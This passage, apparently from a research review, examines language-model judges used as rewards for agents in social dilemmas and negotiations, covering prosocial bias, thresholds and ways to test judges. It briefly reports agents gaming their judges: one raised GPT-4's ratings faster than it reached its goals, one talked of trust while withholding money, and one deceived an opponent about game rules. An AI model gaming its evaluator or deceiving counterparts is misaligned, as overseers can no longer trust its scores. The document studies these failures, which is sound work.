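Without the goal dimension, agreement fell to 81.0%, still far above the 50% expected by chance, even though the remaining dimensions are mostly about conduct. The judge could see the result, so it may have rated winners higher on every dimension. Or the stronger models may have both won more and played more convincingly. Either explanation fits the 0.95 correlation between the ten models' average ratings, again without the goal dimension, and their strength in the games.

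The prisoner's dilemma is one of the 18 competitive games, but it contributes very little to the overall agreement figure. Each of the ten models played it in 54 two-player episodes, so there are 270 episodes with at most one pair each, under 2% of the total. Even if the judge had sided with the exploited player every time, overall agreement could still have exceeded 90%. Most of the evidence comes from games where agents are not expected to be kind to their opponents.

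He and colleagues also had the judge rate the four games of cooperation and coordination, but they report no agreement rate for those. That rate would be more informative, because whoever finishes ahead in a public goods game has contributed less. GPT-5-mini outscored the other players in 69% of its comparisons in this game, and Gemma3-4B in none. A judge that favored the higher scorer would be rewarding free riding, while one that favored the lower scorer would be showing the bias that the good-or-bad labels suggest. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where the higher scorer is always the one who more often defected on a cooperating partner.

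He and colleagues compared opponents within an episode, but a judge used to train an agent usually has to compare the agent's own trajectories across episodes. Against tit-for-tat, for example, constant defection wins by 14 points to 9, while constant cooperation only ties at 30 each. A judge that looks for the winner would therefore pick defection, even though it earns the agent fewer points.

Models therefore do not always favour cooperation when they act as judges. Most do when they are given only a description of a costly act and asked whether it is good or bad. But at least one recent model, given a final score and a stated goal, mostly sided with whoever had more points. A judge that gets a payoff table, a transcript and a vague request to rate the agent's play falls between these conditions, and no study here measures which way it leans.

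### Judging by the final move

The reason for a move can matter as much as the move. A defection may be retaliation, an attempt to exploit a partner or a misreading of the payoffs, and a judge that sees the agent's messages or reasoning could in principle tell these apart. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o wasn't very good at this in an ultimatum game.

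The games lasted up to five rounds, with $10 to divide. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and had it write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before it acted. GPT-4o and three human annotators then judged 162 turns on whether the agent's proposal or decision followed from its reasoning, and whether that reasoning fitted its assigned character.

GPT-4o's verdicts correlated with the human annotators' at 0.28 on average. The correlation was 0.52 for whether a proposal followed from the reasoning, but 0.03 for whether a responder's reasoning fitted its character. Yadav and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's bias toward the final action. If the responder's decision looked right, GPT-4o often approved the turn, even when the annotators had marked it down for incoherent reasoning.

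The figure of 0.03 overstates the problem somewhat. The annotators, who were co-authors of the paper, agreed well about proposals and decisions (0.77 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about character (0.26 and 0.38), so no judge could have matched their character ratings closely. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the task was to check consistency, so the result doesn't show whether it prefers fair offers.

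A bias of this kind would matter for retaliation, though. In the ten-round example, tit-for-tat defects in round six, just as its opponent returns to cooperation. Judged only by that round's payoffs, 5 to 0, the move looks like exploitation of a cooperative partner. A judge can tell that it is a response to a defection only from the previous round or the agent's own explanation. A judge that scores only the visible move would mark tit-for-tat down for that round. It would also give full credit to an agent that concluded it should defect but cooperated by mistake.

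## What a prosocial judge teaches the agent it trains

A judge that marks down one act of retaliation does little harm if a person only reads the score. But if the judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it penalizes retaliation over thousands of episodes, and the agent may stop retaliating altogether. Whether it does depends on the size of the judge's bias and the payoffs of the game.

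### A language model in the training loop

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, replaced the usual reward with a language model's answer to a question. The prompt has four parts:

1. a description of the task, such as the rules of the game
2. the user's objective, given as a few examples or as a short description
3. the episode that the agent has just played, which a program converts to text
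4. a question asking whether the agent's play meets the objective

Another program looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and turns it into a reward of 1 or 0. The user writes the objective once, before training starts.

The judge was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 much older and weaker than current chat models. The agents were small neural networks rather than language models. Kwon and colleagues wrote an exact rule for each objective and used it to check both the judge's verdicts and the trained agents' play. The table shows the percentage that were correct.

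| Task | Judge's verdicts | Comparison's verdicts | Agents trained by the judge | Agents trained by the comparison | Agents trained on the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 91 | 67 | 90 | 67 | 100 |
| Matrix games | 61 | 19 | 88 | 54 | 100 |
| Negotiation | 90 | 50 | 80 | 33 | 84 |

In the matrix games, the comparison is the same language model without an objective in its prompt. In the other two tasks, it is a small classifier trained on the same examples the judge saw.

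In the ultimatum game, the agent was the responder and had to learn which offers to reject. Some users wanted it to reject anything below 30% or 60% of the money, others anything below $10 or $100, and one wanted it to reject everything except an exactly equal split. Kwon and colleagues call this last objective inequity aversion, but it is far stricter than the Fehr–Schmidt formula, under which a responder offered 49 out of 100 would refuse only with an α above 24.5. The 60% rule is more interesting here because it requires the judge to approve of rejecting an even split.

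In the negotiation task, the agent and a fixed partner divided books, hats and balls that each valued differently. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a verdict and a short explanation. Out of a possible 10 points, the agent trained to be a push-over finished an average of 2.95 behind its partner, and the one trained to be competitive finished 2.92 ahead. If the judge had strongly favoured generosity, it should have trained the competitive style less effectively than the push-over style, but the two margins were nearly equal. The test was easy in one respect, though, because the judge could recognise either style by comparing two point totals, which left little room for bias.

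Kwon and colleagues also let ten people choose a style for their own agent. Four chose styles like polite, considerate or compromising, four chose styles like stubborn or ambitious, and two chose versatile. A judge with a fixed preference for kindness would have worked against the four who wanted a stubborn or ambitious agent. With the users' own examples in the prompt, the agents scored 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5 for matching the chosen style. Agents trained on the same examples with the verdicts reversed scored 1.56.

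### Verdicts without an objective

The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes. The prompt listed a game's four possible outcomes and gave no examples, and the model had to identify which outcomes met an objective. The four objectives were the largest total payoff, equal payoffs, the best result for whoever gets least, and Pareto-optimality, which means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

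The judge did much worse when the prompt asked only which outcomes the players should select. Its verdicts were right 19% of the time instead of 61%, and the agents it trained were right 54% of the time instead of 88%. Agents scored higher than verdicts because an agent needed to find only one correct outcome, while a verdict counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome. Chance also raised the agents' scores, since two of the four outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma are equal and three are Pareto-optimal.

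Kwon and colleagues don't report which outcomes the model favoured when the objective was missing, so we can't tell whether it defaulted to cooperative ones. They describe its answers as close to random, with invented payoffs and incoherent reasoning. Random guessing would have been right 8–17% of the time, depending on the objective.

GPT-3 scored too low to have had a strong cooperative default. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal and gives the largest total, equal payoffs and the highest minimum payoff, so it meets all four objectives. The cooperative outcome also meets all four in the usual versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt. A model that always named only that outcome would therefore have been right in at least three of the four games, or 75% of the time, and GPT-3 scored far below that.

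The same overlap makes the experiment a poor test for bias when the prompt states an objective. None of the four objectives asks for one player's gain, so a judge that ignored the objective and approved of cooperation would have looked accurate in most of these games. The agent also chose a joint outcome, not its own move, so it never had an incentive to defect on a partner.

### How large a bias has to be

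Simple algebra shows when a biased score changes what an agent learns. The formulas are illustrative, because nobody has fitted them to a judge's scores.

Suppose that the user wants the agent to earn as many points as possible, but the judge's score is the agent's payoff plus λ times the other player's. In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, the scores are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
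| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + λ |

Cooperating scores higher than defecting against a defector once λ exceeds 1/4, and against a cooperator once λ exceeds 2/3, just as it would for a player who gives weight λ to the other player's points. Above 2/3, cooperation is the dominant move, so the agent learns to cooperate whatever its opponent does.

Below 1/4, the bias changes three of the four scores but not the ranking of the moves. An algorithm that maximizes the score still learns to defect, so a judge can be measurably biased and still train the right agent.

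Between the two thresholds, the best move is the opposite of the other player's. If two copies of an agent train against each other there, neither constant cooperation nor constant defection is stable. They are in balance when each cooperates with probability

$$\frac{4\lambda - 1}{1 + \lambda},$$

which is two-thirds at λ = 0.5. The user would see an agent that cooperates most of the time and might take this for incomplete training.

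The thresholds depend on the payoffs, and are (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector and (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Tewolde and colleagues used, both equal 1/2. A judge with a λ of 0.6 would make cooperation dominant in that game but not in the 5-3-1-0 version, so testing the judge on one payoff table doesn't show what it will teach on another.

A judge that cares about equality teaches something else. If it scores the agent by the Fehr–Schmidt formula with β above 0.4, it favours cooperating with a cooperator but not with a defector, just as a player with those preferences would. If the agent has to move without knowing what its partner will do, the lesson depends on whom it trains with. When partners cooperate with probability $q$, cooperation scores higher if

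$$q\,(5\beta - 2) > (1 - q)(1 + 5\alpha).$$

With β at 0.6 and α at the human average of 0.426, this requires $q$ to be above 76%. The same judge would therefore train an agent to cooperate if its partners are very cooperative, but to defect if they are a mix of cooperators and defectors.

A judge that answers only yes or no, like the one Kwon and colleagues used, gives every outcome it approves of the same reward of 1. If the judge approves of both mutual cooperation and exploitation, the agent has no reason to switch from one to the other, and what it learns depends on which one it happened to try first.

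It is unclear which formula is closer to a real judge. Pires and colleagues found that most models approved of helping people in bad standing more often than of refusing them, which fits a positive λ better than the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The models that Hosseini and Khanna tested also put total value before equality unless the prompt asked for fairness. But GPT-4o and Claude usually picked the equal division from a menu, so a judge could fit the positive-λ formula in a dilemma and the Fehr–Schmidt formula when dividing something.

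Agents learn the social preferences that researchers build into their rewards. Piche and colleagues trained cooperators on the sum of both players' points (λ = 1), and these agents kept giving to greedy opponents who gave nothing back. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), agents in a simple grid world collected apples and could press a button that gave apples to another agent. Agents with a built-in dislike of being ahead pressed it even when this could only lower their own payoff. *MoralReason* (2025) describes similar work by Tennant and colleagues, who trained language models in games with rewards based on several moral theories. In all three cases, researchers put the preference into the reward on purpose, whereas a biased judge would add it without the researchers intending it.

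### Where the bias helps and where it costs

If the user wants a high joint payoff, a λ of 1 is the correct objective rather than a bias. This applies to a team of agents that work for the same person, or to a system that will mostly interact with copies of itself. Even in these cases, a judge that approves of every cooperative move can train agents that outsiders can exploit.

Outside agents can quickly learn to exploit an agent that gives way. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximize its own points against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that stayed fixed and used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit its opponent in Trust-and-Split, a game in which coins are worth more to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the resulting split. An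 agent that a generous judge had trained to give way would be easy to exploit in the same way.

Bargaining for a client is the obvious place to expect harm, but the two kinds of bias differ there. Suppose that the agent takes $x$ out of a fixed sum $N$ and the other side gets the rest. A judge that adds λ times the other side's share gives a score of

$$x + \lambda(N - x) = \lambda N + (1 - \lambda)x.$$

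For any λ below 1, the score still rises with $x$, so the agent learns to take as much as it can get. A preference for equality is more damaging because, when β is above 0.5, an even split gets the highest score under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, as it does for a proposer. The agent then learns to settle for half even when it could have got its client 70%.

Most real negotiations cover several issues, and a positive λ hurts the client in those too. If an item is worth 4 points to the client and 7 to the other side, a good negotiator would trade it for something the client values more. But a judge with λ above 4/7 scores the agent higher for giving the item away than for keeping it.

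Piche and colleagues point out that cooperation brings no joint benefit in a two-player zero-sum game, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The score becomes $(1-\lambda)x$, where $x$ is the agent's payoff. The ranking of moves again stays the same for any λ below 1, but the differences between scores shrink. At a λ of 0.8, only a fifth of the original difference between a good move and a bad one remains, so random errors in the judge's scores can hide that difference more easily. A judge that dislikes unequal results could still do harm if its β is above 0.5, because it would then score a draw above a win. For most other judges, a zero-sum game leaves little room for a prosocial bias.

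### Negotiators trained without a judge

Researchers who train agents to bargain for one side often do so without a judge. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers in negotiations over contracts with seven to ten issues. The reward was the final contract's value to the seller, minus a penalty for failing to agree and small deductions for malformed or drawn-out negotiations. They didn't score individual turns because that would have required a judge or a rule about concessions, and either would have built in a strategy that the seller was supposed to discover.

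The best 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.60 against buyers it had not trained with, on a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.52 in the same role and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.50, but the untrained 12-billion-parameter model already matched them. The two largest sellers had learned to open with ambitious proposals covering about six terms. These proposals would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller, about 0.13 more than the final deals. A judge that scored each turn for considerate behaviour might have penalised these openings before they could lead to a better deal. Tabacof and Joglekar didn't train a seller with a judge, so their results can't show how a judge would have affected the seller's score.

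*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an even larger gain for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on economic rewards, which captured more than twice as much surplus as models such as GPT-5.4.

Imitation can instead make an agent concede more. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model conceded too much in 17.3% of games where it had to protect the resources it needed most. That share rose to 29.4% after training on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning brought it down to 13.6%. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences contributes to early concessions in general, because it rewards agreeable answers and agreeable negotiators give way too soon. This hypothesis is about players, but a judge with the same post-training could reward the same habit in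 others.

### Training on judged social skill

Some agents are trained using a language model's judgment of their social conduct. Much of this training builds on *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a role-playing environment with 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Two agents talk for up to 20 turns, each with a private goal, such as selling a chair for $90 when the buyer hopes to pay $80. GPT-4 then rates them on the same seven dimensions that He and colleagues later used for games.

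One of the seven scores is for relationship, which runs from −5 to 5 and measures whether the conversation preserved or improved the agent's ties and reputation. Goal completion runs from 0 to 10. The overall score is an unweighted average of all seven, so a point for relationship counts as much as a point for goal completion. Training on the overall score would therefore give relationship a fixed weight, like λ, even if the judge had no bias.

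GPT-4's ratings of model players correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for goal completion and 0.56 for relationship. When the two disagreed, GPT-4's rating was usually higher.

As a player, GPT-4 compromised more readily than people did. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at $454, while a person opened at $400 and often closed below GPT-4's target. When GPT-4 played with people on 20 hard tasks, it scored 4.85 for goal completion and they scored 5.95. The relationship scores were 0.70 and 0.60, too close to tell apart, so GPT-4's readiness to compromise didn't gain it much goodwill.

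Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, used the ratings to train an agent. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on conversations between copies of GPT-4. Then they had it talk to itself and trained it further on the conversations that GPT-4 rated highest for goal completion. The judge's ratings therefore determine which conduct the agent is trained to repeat, although this isn't reinforcement learning with a score after every episode.

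On the hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 for goal completion, nearly as high as the 5.89 it gave a GPT-4 agent. People gave the trained model 4.29 and the GPT-4 agent 5.25, so GPT-4 overrated them by 1.42 and 0.64 points. It overrated the trained model more as training went on, which means the model was learning to raise GPT-4's scores faster than it was learning to reach its goals.

People also rated the trained model 1.91 points higher on relationship than the original Mistral, although Wang and colleagues never selected conversations on that basis. This could have happened if the judge preferred friendly agents, but copying GPT-4 could also have caused it. The simplest explanation is that the original model could barely hold a conversation. In one scenario Wang and colleagues studied closely, it stayed engaged in only 22% of episodes.

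### Rewarding goodwill directly

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing what happens when a judge rewards goodwill. After each conversation, GPT-4o estimated how much each utterance had contributed to the result. A smaller reward model learned to predict those scores from the conversation so far, and its predictions served as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper compared rewards based on a single dimension with rewards based on the average of relationship, knowledge gained and goal completion. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on the hard tasks.

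| Reward used in training | Relationship | Goal completion |
|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 2.49 | 6.76 |
| Goal completion | 2.49 | 7.21 |
| Relationship | 3.61 | 7.24 |
| Relationship, knowledge and goal | 3.41 | 7.81 |

Rewarding the agent for relationship raised its relationship score by more than a point, while rewarding it for the goal left that score unchanged. The agent therefore learns the goodwill that a judge rewards, at least as scored by a similar judge. Its goal completion score didn't fall either, which seems like good news for users with a selfish objective.

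Zhou and colleagues note that most Sotopia scenarios are fundamentally cooperative, so getting on well with the other person usually helps. Rewarding the agent for a good relationship could hurt its results in a scenario where the other side gains exactly what the agent gives up. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had reached its goal, and it may count a pleasant conversation as progress.

The human ratings give some reason to worry about this, because they rose much less than GPT-4o's when Yu and colleagues added relationship and knowledge to the goal reward.

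| Model | Goal completion, rated by GPT-4o | Goal completion, rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the Sotopia-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Switching from the goal reward to the combined reward raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 points and human raters' by 0.09. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent isn't exploiting its judge, because its scores also improved with five different evaluator models, five different partners and human raters. The improvement over the Sotopia-π method does look real, but it was about half as large in human ratings (0.48 points) as in GPT-4o's (0.97). Agreement among several language models is also weak evidence if they all favor the same friendly style. We can't tell from the human ratings whether GPT-4o overrated friendliness in particular, because the combined reward added knowledge-seeking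 as well.

### From a judge's taste to an agent's habits

The clearest evidence that a judge's preferences carry over to the model it trains comes from medicine and science. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small base model, Qwen3-4B, with five judges that all used the same written criteria. On a test of medical answers, the resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Changing only the judge therefore shifted the score by up to 0.043, about half the 0.082 gained by training with the best judge.

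Some of the difference was stylistic. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. On a smaller test that cut off long answers, the trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Every judge used the same criteria, so something about this judge must have caused long answers to score higher.

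A judge's preference for cooperation could reach an agent in the same way, but no published experiment appears to have traced that preference from a judge to the agent it trained. Yu and colleagues told their judge to score relationships, so the preference came from the researchers. Pires and colleagues measured what judges approve of but didn't train an agent on the verdicts. Piche and colleagues did train agents, but on points, without a judge.

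An experiment could close this gap by training copies of one agent in the same dilemma with the same selfish scoring instructions. One copy would learn from the game's points and the others from judges that approve of defection at different rates. If the copies trained by judges that approve of defection less often cooperated more and earned less than the copy trained on points, the bias would have passed from judge to agent. The opponents should include one that never retaliates, because even a selfish agent learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat for most of the game.

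## Testing and correcting a judge before training

A judge's prosocial bias can affect an agent only through the judge's scores, so a user can check the scores for it before training starts. But a preference for fairness is an error only if the user doesn't share it, so the user first has to decide what the agent should achieve.

### Does the user want prosocial play?

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines what people expect of a model that acts for somebody else. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible move was and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings measure what people think others would approve of.

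In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated eleven ways to split £10 in the dictator game. Half rated choices made by the dictator, and the rest rated choices made by a language model on the dictator's behalf. An even split got the highest average rating in both groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, people rated the model's choice lower than the person's for every gift up to £7, and the gap was largest, at 0.21, for a gift of £4. Much of this gap may reflect a dislike of leaving such a decision to a model at all, rather than a demand for more generosity from models, because even the model's equal split was rated 0.20 lower than the person's.

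In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible ultimatum offer. When a model had made the offer for somebody, participants rated rejecting offers above half as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate, but rated rejecting low offers as no more appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people dislike a model being too generous with the money of the person it represents. Participants also found it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on a person's behalf as for the person to do so. A judge that marks an agent down for every rejection is more conciliatory than these participants.

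A prosocial default arguably isn't a bias. If users haven't said what they want, an even split is a sound guess at what most people consider appropriate, so a judge that rewards it may be doing what its user would want. This is a fair defence of offers up to half, but not of more generous ones. It also relies on the opinions of bystanders. Niszczota and Antoniou mention that people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives, but wouldn't want to own one. People could similarly approve of fair negotiators but prefer to hire a tough one.

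The defence fails once users have said that they want something else. Of the ten people who chose a negotiating style in the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, four wanted a tough agent and four wanted a considerate one. Ten people are too few to show how common either preference is (the 95% interval for four out of ten is 12% to 74%), but their choices show that no single default suits everybody. Asking the user takes one question and can prevent a wrong guess from being repeated in every training episode.

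Even a user who wants the agent to behave like an ordinary decent person may not want what a prosocial judge teaches. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) fitted people's choices and found that most people care about a stranger's payoff but weight their own about nine times as heavily, which is a λ of about 0.11 in the previous section's notation. A judge with this λ would still train an agent to defect in the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, where the ranking of moves doesn't change until λ reaches 1/4. The conversion to λ is rough because their formula has seven parameters, some of them for inequality.

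This first step should produce a sentence or two that a stranger could apply, such as "Only the agent's own total over the episode counts. The other player's points count for nothing, and the agent must not lie."

### Pairs that separate the two payoffs

The basic test gives the judge two trajectories from the same game and asks which agent played better, under the scoring instructions planned for training. Let Δx be the difference in the agent's points between the two trajectories and Δy the difference in the other player's points. After a few hundred pairs, the user fits

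$$P(\text{judge picks the first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta y)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the weight on the agent's points, $b$ is the weight on the other player's points, and $c$ measures any bias toward the trajectory that comes first. The ratio $b/a$ is λ.

As a made-up example, suppose the fit gives 0.30 for $a$ and 0.24 for $b$. Then λ is 0.8, which is above the upper threshold of 2/3 for the 5-3-1-0 game, so an agent trained on this judge's scores would learn to cooperate whatever its opponent does.

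This bias would be easy to miss when reading individual verdicts. If the judge chooses between mutual cooperation (3, 3) and exploiting a cooperator (5, 0), the exponent is −2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.24 = 0.12, ignoring $c$, so it picks cooperation 53% of the time. Telling 53% from 50% takes about a thousand independent answers. If the judge instead compares ten-round episodes against an opponent that always cooperates, the point differences are ten times larger, and the same weights make it pick the constant cooperator over the constant defector 77% of the time. Comparing whole episodes therefore reveals the bias with far fewer answers, provided that the judge's sensitivity to points doesn't fade as the totals grow.

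The two payoffs must also vary independently. If every trajectory divides a fixed sum, Δy is always −Δx, and the fit can recover only $a - b$. The invented judge would then show a weight of 0.06 on the agent's points and look like a noisy but unbiased judge of profit. A user can avoid this by including pairs in which the agent earns the same in both trajectories and only the other player's points differ. A judge with a selfish objective has no reason to prefer either trajectory, so a consistent choice reveals $b$ directly. Pairs in which both players do better in the same trajectory test whether the judge can read the record.

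In the most informative pairs, the agent gives up a fixed number of points while the other player's gain increases from pair to pair. If the judge switches its preference when a loss of 2 points brings the other player 2.5, then λ is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and no regression is needed to estimate it.

As in tests of players, the moves should have neutral names that change from pair to pair, and the judge should see each pair in both orders. Changing which moves lead to which payoffs also helps. When Kwon and colleagues scrambled the payoffs in their matrix games, stating the objective improved the judge's accuracy by 36 points, compared with 48 in the usual versions. They suspect that the judge had seen the usual versions in its training data. A judge that recognises a standard prisoner's dilemma may be repeating a verdict from that data.

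### Noise and inequality

Some of a judge's answers will be random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted the play of three open models with a rule that allows for this. With some probability ε, the model ignores the payoffs and picks any option with equal chance. For a judge choosing between two trajectories, the formula becomes

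$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

To estimate ε, a user needs repeated answers to the same question. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, running 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once. The repeats measured how much a model's choices varied, and the single runs covered more of the game. A user with a limited number of judge queries can split them the same way.

A judge may also penalize unequal scores between the players. Subtracting $k|x - y|$ from each trajectory's value, $ax + by$, accounts for this. In the invented example, any $k$ above about 0.13 would turn a judge that rewards cooperating with everybody into one that rewards cooperating only with cooperators, because a player who cooperates with a defector ends up 5 points behind.

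The fit doesn't need separate penalties for being ahead and being behind. The same value can be written as

$$(a+b)\,x - (k+b)\max(x-y,0) - (k-b)\max(y-x,0),$$

so a positive $b$ already means that the judge minds the agent being ahead more than it minds the agent being behind. Corazzini and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma and contrasted it with people's, but Stanley and colleagues found it in people too. A user therefore shouldn't fix the order of the two penalties in advance.

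### Why the pairs should come from the real game

Showing the judge two pairs of totals, such as "17 and 17" and "20 and 15", without any record of play, would take less work. Researchers use menus like this to measure people's social preferences. Abels and colleagues compared this method with social dilemmas on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. On 15 such menus, without instructions about what to value, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's (a λ of roughly 1). In three social dilemmas, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight.

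A menu test would have put these models above both thresholds for the 5-3-1-0 game, but their play puts them below both. Poor planning can't explain the difference, because it persisted in the last round, when there were no later moves to plan for. By contrast, a model fitted to choices in one game predicted choices in the other games fairly well. The three models were players with something at stake, so a judge might not change in the same way between a menu and a full record. Still, the size of the change is a good reason to use complete trajectories from the game the agent will train on, in the format the judge will see.

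### Retaliation and unprovoked defection

Total points don't show who defected first. The trajectories below separate retaliation from unprovoked defection in six rounds of the 5-3-1-0 game. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the agent's move is listed first. Both players cooperate in the four rounds the table omits.

| Agent's play | Round 3 | Round 4 | Agent's points | Other's points |
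|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliates | C, D | D, C | 17 | 17 |
| Forgives | C, D | C, C | 15 | 20 |
| Defects first, then accepts punishment | D, C | C, D | 17 | 17 |
| Defects unprovoked, without punishment | C, C | D, C | 20 | 15 |
| Cooperates throughout | C, C | C, C | 18 | 18 |

The agent that retaliates and the agent that defects first each defect once and earn the same number of points, and so do their opponents. If a judge rates the agent that retaliates higher, it must be taking the order of events into account. A user who wants an agent that reciprocates should look for a judge that does this. A judge that counts only the agent's points should rate the two equally.

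Two other comparisons test whether the judge approves when the agent gains points and the other player loses them. In one, the agent retaliates instead of forgiving. In the other, it defects unprovoked instead of cooperating throughout. In both cases the agent ends up with 2 more points and the other player with 3 fewer. A judge that approves only of the retaliation may be responding to the provocation, or it may only be penalizing unequal totals, because retaliation closes a 5-point gap and unprovoked defection opens one. The pair with equal totals can distinguish these two explanations.

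If the agent can send messages, some test pairs should have identical moves but differ in whether the messages are friendly or blunt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) altered a small Qwen model's internal activity to make it sound more forgiving. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, rated these responses as more forgiving. This was partly reasonable, because its task was to rate how strongly a response expressed forgiveness. But an agent trained on such ratings could still learn to talk about trust while keeping the money.

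### Letting the rules count the points

If the objective is about points and a program has access to the payoffs, the most reliable correction is to have the program, rather than the judge, compute that part of the reward by adding up the agent's points. The judge then answers only questions the rules can't settle, such as whether the agent lied, so its bias toward cooperation can influence the reward much less.

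Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, used a computed length penalty to correct a judge that did not discourage padding on its own. They trained small models for the role-playing scenarios of Sotopia, using the judge's estimate of how much each reply had advanced the agent's goal. A program multiplied that estimate by a factor that shrank as the reply ran past a target length. Without this factor, the Qwen agent's average output per turn grew from 647 to 1,617 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its goal completion on hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56 out of 10.

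This correction can't be used when nobody can put a number on the outcome, as in many real negotiations. The bias can also return through the narrow question, because a judge asked whether the agent deceived its partner may answer yes to any unprovoked defection. Running the same pairs on that question would show whether this happens. The size of the penalty matters too. If the penalty for a lie is 3 points, the agent will learn to lie whenever lying gains it more than 3.

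### Stating the objective and explaining an example

If a judge has to score the whole trajectory, its instructions should state whose points count. Kwon and colleagues used a judge with a stated objective to train agents in matrix games. The agents chose a correct outcome every time when the objective was the largest total payoff or equal payoffs, and 75% of the time for the other two objectives. The judge also defined one of the four objectives partly wrong. Asking the judge to define the objective before it scores anything would catch this kind of mistake.

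Abels and colleagues tested how precisely models follow stated priorities, again with the models as players rather than judges. Telling models to care only about their own payoff reduced the partner's share of the weight on money to 0.05 on average, and telling them to care only about the partner's payoff raised it to 0.93. Models followed intermediate priorities less precisely. Instructions meant to give money a third of the total weight, with the rest on equality or the environment, produced a fitted weight of 0.47, and instructions meant to give it half produced 0.48. So a purely selfish objective is among the easier ones to convey. A user who wants "mostly my points, with some regard for the other side" would do better to give a formula.

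A judge can follow an objective too literally, as the judges tested by Pires and colleagues did when told to maximise cooperation. The SocialGym judge mostly rewarded the agent's lead over the other player. A judge that does this has a λ of −1 and can favour play that lowers the agent's own score, so the instructions should ask for a high total and avoid the word "win". The paired test also detects a judge that rewards the lead, because $b$ comes out negative.

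Some objectives are easier to show with examples than to define. In the ultimatum game, Kwon and colleagues gave the judge a single example with a short explanation. Dropping the explanation cut the accuracy of the judge's verdicts by about 32 percentage points on average and the accuracy of the trained agents by about 29. The explanation identifies the user's objective, whereas an example such as rejecting $8 out of $100 fits almost every objective in that experiment, from a minimum of $10 to an exactly even split. Ten examples without explanations also worked well, since together they rule out most of the wrong objectives.

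Explanations mattered in the negotiation task too. With the original prompt, the judge recognised stubborn bargaining with 97% accuracy. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", lowered accuracy to 91%, and using other example negotiations lowered it to 93%. Changing or removing the explanations lowered it to 79%. This is the best evidence for any correction involving a judge, because Kwon and colleagues also measured the effect on the trained agents. But a current model may need less help than their judge did to infer a rule from one example.

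An explanation can also give the judge the wrong rule. If a user marks a defection as good "because the other player had it coming", the judge may start to penalise profitable defections that nobody provoked. Examples should include both approved and rejected play, and the explanation should refer to the objective. The user also needs new pairs to check the final wording, since a prompt tuned on one set of pairs will perform better on that set than on others. Kwon and colleagues used one game, Battle of the Sexes, to choose the wording of their matrix-game prompts, and kept the same structure for the other three.

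### Several judges

Combining judges from different developers can remove errors that only one of them makes. Wang and colleagues used a Qwen model as the judge during training and GPT-4o for the evaluation, to avoid fitting the agent to one model's preferences. When they compared two training methods, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ranked them in the same order as GPT-4o. Human annotators also preferred the higher-ranked method, and a check of conversations from the agent trained with it found no sign that the agent was exploiting its judge.

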